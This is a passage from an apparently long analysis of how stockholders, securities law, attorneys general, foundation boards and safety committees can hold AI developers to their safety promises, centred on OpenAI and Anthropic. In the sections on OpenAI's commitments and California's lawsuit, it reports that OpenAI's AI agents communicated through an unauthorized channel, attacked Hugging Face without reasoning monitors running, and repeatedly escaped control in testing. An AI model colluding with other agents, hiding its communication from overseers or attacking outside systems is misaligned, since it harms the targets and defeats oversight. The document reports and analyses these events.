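Experts disagree about how easily other companies could copy Tesla. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* worries that a company could reincorporate as soon as it receives a damaging inspection demand. Another, Lawrence Hamermesh, replies that judges can refuse to enforce a change made to escape a lawsuit, and that Tesla had a different motive.

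### Which harms attract suits?

Almost all these suits began with a loss that could be measured in money. The Groq plaintiffs say they received too little in a sale, and the Tesla plaintiffs point to the value of xAI. The copyright suits depend on what the companies may have to pay. According to Schnipper, Nvidia's shares fell 14.8 percent in the week after Huang told the board about the relationship. Newell explains that it is hard to interest plaintiffs' lawyers in a bad event that does little direct harm to the company's business.

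This makes catastrophic risk a poor subject for a derivative suit until a catastrophe happens. A developer may lose no money when a model nearly escapes its control, whereas it does lose money when it settles a copyright case, even if nobody was in danger.

Harm to outsiders can still lead to a suit against directors once it becomes expensive for the company. The D&O Diary mentions a derivative case against Uber's directors that followed extensive litigation over sexual assaults, and the suits against Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors followed deaths. A serious AI accident would probably lead to a similar suit.

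The difference between listed and private companies explains part of the pattern. A listed company has many more potential plaintiffs, and losses show immediately in its share price. Pension funds, which brought several of the leading oversight cases, can buy listed stock directly but often invest in private companies through a venture fund, which is then the stockholder. Newell adds that some fast-growing private companies carry little directors' insurance for their size. That limits what a plaintiff can collect, because a Delaware company cannot reimburse its directors for a derivative settlement.

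The copyright cases illustrate how being publicly listed affects a company's exposure to derivative suits. Anthropic was private when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, but the known derivative suits over training data are against listed companies. Most of those companies' copyright cases had not led to a large payment.

No AI developer has yet had a safety failure that cost it a great deal of money, and this is a more likely reason than listing status for the lack of suits about safety. Alphabet and Microsoft were listed long before they built advanced AI models, and the suits against them are about training data, privacy and commercial prospects. Blue Bell was private, and its stockholder still brought a landmark safety case. If the lack of a costly failure is the reason, new listings will bring more suits against AI developers' directors, but few of them will be about catastrophic risk until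 there is a large loss.

### What securities-fraud suits add

A public listing also makes it much easier to sue over what a developer has said about safety. Federal securities law forbids false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. People who bought stock because of such a statement, and lost money when the truth came out, can sue the company and the executives responsible. They generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Any money recovered goes to the investors, rather than to the company as in a derivative suit.

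This law also covers private sales of stock. But when a stock trades in an active market, courts can presume that everyone who paid the market price relied on the company's public statements, which lets one plaintiff sue for thousands of buyers. Investors whose shares came from an IPO can also sue if the registration statement contained an important error. The company is liable even if the error was innocent, and its directors must show that they took reasonable care to avoid liability themselves.

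People who bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 bought too late to bring a derivative suit over the February revision of its safety framework. They could still sue if the registration statement had seriously misdescribed how the company applies that framework, and they would not need to hold a 2 percent stake or show that the board was conflicted.

They would also have far more to gain. Suppose the developer in the running example sells 50 million shares to the public at $500 each. Its registration statement says that it pauses training when a model crosses the threshold, but it has secretly kept training one that did. When the truth comes out, the price falls to $450, and the buyers lose $50 a share, or $2.5 billion in total. Most securities suits that succeed settle for a small part of the claimed loss, but even 2 percent would be $1 a share, while a $100 million derivative recovery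 would be worth about 10 cents a share.

State investigations can give investors a reason to look at a company's earlier statements. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for its IPO, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). If similar news lowered a listed developer's stock price, lawyers would search the developer's past statements for anything the investigation contradicted. An investigation alone would not prove those statements false.

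Securities law punishes deception, though, and a company can be reckless without deceiving anyone. If the AI developer openly deletes its promise to pause, it hasn't deceived investors about the change, and if the share price rises in response, they have no loss to sue over. The company also pays most settlements, so the cost falls largely on its current stockholders and insurers rather than on the directors who made the decision.

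The threat of these suits gives developers another reason, besides SB 53, to avoid precise safety promises. Courts usually treat a statement such as "we take safety seriously" as too general to mislead an investor, but a promise such as "we will pause training above this threshold" is specific enough to be false.

A securities suit can, however, create the loss that a derivative suit needs. If the developer paid $500 million to settle with investors, a stockholder could try to make the directors repay the company. Schnipper's complaint already draws on a securities class action against Nvidia, and the Microsoft derivative suit came in the same month as a class action accusing the company of overstating its AI prospects. In a follow-on suit over safety, the stockholder would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, but would no longer have to explain how a false safety promise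 had hurt the company.

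## If stockholders do not act, who else can?

State attorneys general, the bodies that appoint directors, and individual directors can all act before a weaker safety policy costs the company any money. California went furthest in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. But nobody can force them to act. OpenAI is also the only developer covered here that has publicly made detailed safety commitments to state officials.

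| Who | What they can see | What they can compel | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Regular briefings from OpenAI, and records by subpoena | Penalties and changes in conduct, through a court | Sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
| Delaware's attorney general | Much the same at OpenAI | Compliance with OpenAI's commitments, through a court | Subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026 |
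| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Whatever OpenAI Group's board receives on safety, through the committee's chair | A halt to a model's release | Formally requested two delays |
| OpenAI Foundation | Most of what OpenAI Group's directors know, because nine people sit on both boards | Replacement of any director | No public removal over safety |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Proposed changes to the safety framework | Replacement of four of seven directors | No public removal over safety |
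| A sitting director | Nearly all company records | Access to those records | Unknown, because these requests are private |

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's parent is a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could therefore have objected to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions.

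The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI protects the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group's board as long as the Foundation holds special Class N stock. According to Bracy (2026), the Foundation would keep that control even if it sold its entire financial stake. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit or to sell the company.

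The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. It can stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend its board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Neither requirement covers changes to the safety framework, so this agreement would not require OpenAI to warn the state if it deleted a promise like the one in the running example.

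The contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group may require the committee to approve such a deletion. OpenAI agreed to give California a copy of that contract but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a policy change made without the committee's approval broke the contract.

California can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum gives no such right to stockholders, employees or the public. The attorneys general can also use their general authority over charities. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that they could intervene if the Foundation kept directors at OpenAI Group who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Unlike stockholders, the attorneys general would not need to own shares, show demand futility or prove that the company lost money.

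Senior OpenAI Group staff must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review matters that require 21 days' notice, so the state would have to pay for a specialist to assess a weaker safety framework.

### Has OpenAI kept those promises?

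In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the 20 commitments one by one. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed that it was complying with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three:

- **The mission-only clause.** The coalition's doubts center on the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had been communicating through an unauthorized channel, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on those evaluations.
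- **Resources for the Foundation.** The coalition found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The safety committee consists entirely of part-time directors.
- **A majority of independent directors.** OpenAI Group's own board decides which directors are independent. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

These are reasons to investigate, but the coalition does not claim to have proved a breach. It did not know, for example, whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the review publicly, though it has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

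One of the coalition's complaints is out of date. The coalition said OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which the agreements required it to do by late October. The Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9.

The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in the *Musk* trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said he had met no pushback. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, resolve every conflict between mission and money in favor of money. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that claim, but he did not say how long the delays lasted, so they may have cost OpenAI very little.

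### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026. The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's business practices and impose civil penalties, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). No private stockholder has publicly sought anything comparable from an AI developer over a safety failure.

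The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

California brought the case under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, rather than claiming that OpenAI had broken the 2025 memorandum. Those laws also apply to other companies, so the state could bring a similar case against a developer that had promised it nothing. Federal regulators can also investigate without such a promise. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the critics' review *OpenAI Report Card*.

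A state can subpoena emails and test logs that a stockholder could rarely inspect under SB 21. But California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Officials may therefore need a judge's help to get records, as stockholders do.

The larger weakness is that an attorney general can choose not to act. Voters in both states elect their attorneys general, and a new one may have other priorities. California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy, and its first term requires both headquarters to stay there. California sued anyway, but only after a widely reported attack, and a quiet vote to drop a safety promise would attract much less attention.

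### Replacing the directors

A foundation or trust can replace the directors it appoints without proving bad faith to a court. In the running example, the trust could do this even if the board's vote to delete the pause promise was informed and lawful.

At OpenAI, the difficulty is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. To replace that board, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need a majority of six, so at least four of the nine would have to vote to remove themselves and their colleagues. Kolter and Christiano could more easily persuade them to remove one or two people.

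The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor speed. It receives more OpenAI stock if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warns could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases. The Foundation also has a financial reason for caution, because a disastrous release could destroy the value of that stock, but its stake still makes it a less neutral guardian than a body without one.

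OpenAI's other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26 percent of the stock at the restructuring and an estimated 22 percent after the 2026 funding round. If every share had an equal vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90 percent of the other votes would have been needed at the first figure and about 85 percent at the second. The Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could not use this power to install their own candidate, but the threat of removal could still discourage a director from putting safety ahead of profit.

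Anthropic's trust avoids both problems because its trustees are outsiders with no financial interest in the company. But outsiders may know less than board members. Under the May 2025 rules, the board had to consult the trust before changing the safety framework, so the trustees should have heard about a proposed deletion. Consultation would not have revealed a dangerous test result that management kept to itself.

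Removing directors is also a drastic response to one decision. The trustees might dislike a weaker safety policy but value a director's judgment on everything else. No Anthropic director appears to have lost a seat over the February 2026 revision. The trustees may have agreed with it or thought replacing directors would do more harm.

### What can a sitting director find out?

Directors have a much stronger right to records than stockholders. Section 220 lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as director. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a stockholder has to prove that their purpose is proper. Delaware courts have long treated a director's access as nearly unlimited. That access usually includes legal advice the company received while the director served, unless the director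 and the company had openly become adversaries.

SB 21's list of nine categories defines "books and records", so a company might argue that it limits directors as well as stockholders. A court would probably be reluctant to read the law that way, because directors cannot oversee a risk if management can keep the relevant records from them.

If the chief executive of the developer in the running example hid the safety team's memo, any of the trust's four directors could ask for it, along with the raw test results and the executives' messages. They would still need a reason to look, such as a safety report that did not arrive or a warning from an employee.

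A director who found the memo could do little with it alone. Directors owe the company confidentiality, so the director could not give the memo to a newspaper or to Fund A. A director also cannot sue on the company's behalf merely because they are a director. But the director could attach the memo to a proposal to restore the promise and ask the board to vote. Even if the proposal failed, the memo would then be among the materials provided to the board for an action, so a stockholder with a proper purpose could inspect it.

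If the trust replaced its four directors, the new majority would control the company's files and legal privilege. It could release the lawyer's advice about SB 53, which a stockholder would probably never see, and use it in a suit against the former directors.

Kolter and Christiano lack this inspection right at OpenAI Group because they are not its directors. Kolter is entitled to the information OpenAI Group's board receives, but that would not include a memo management never sent to the board. The Foundation can also ask OpenAI Group for staff and access to its research. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, but most of its members would be ruling on a request to a company they also direct.

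### State penalties for breaking a published framework

California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 lets the developer weaken the framework openly. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

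In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53, California's AI safety law. To comply with the law, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, which promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. If California won the maximum penalty for all three alleged violations, OpenAI would owe $3 million, about 0.0004 percent of its $852 billion valuation.

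OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is broader. Not For Private Gain points out that only the older policy commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once the model reaches certain critical capabilities. OpenAI could therefore argue that breaking that commitment would not violate SB 53. The state would have a better claim if OpenAI had misled people about following the older policy, because California's unfair competition law also covers deceptive statements. Developers can limit their liability under SB 53 by putting their strictest promises in a separate document.

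Some serious incidents also fall outside the law's reporting rules. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lawmakers had earlier limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.

When a developer does report an incident, stockholders may never learn of it. California's public records law does not cover these reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state also keeps confidential the summaries it receives of developers' risk assessments for models they use internally. A stockholder who needs a credible basis for an inspection demand therefore cannot get these documents from the state, though there are good reasons not to publish details that could help an attacker.

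New York will be able to impose somewhat larger penalties from January 2027, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. As in California, private citizens cannot sue for these penalties.

The modest fines matter less if a case produces a court order or evidence that stockholders can use. But officials first have to discover the violation, and in the strongest version of the running example, the directors agree to keep it secret. The state would then depend on someone inside the company to report it. SB 53 protects employees who do so, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed. A contractor who reported that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore take a greater legal risk than an employee would.
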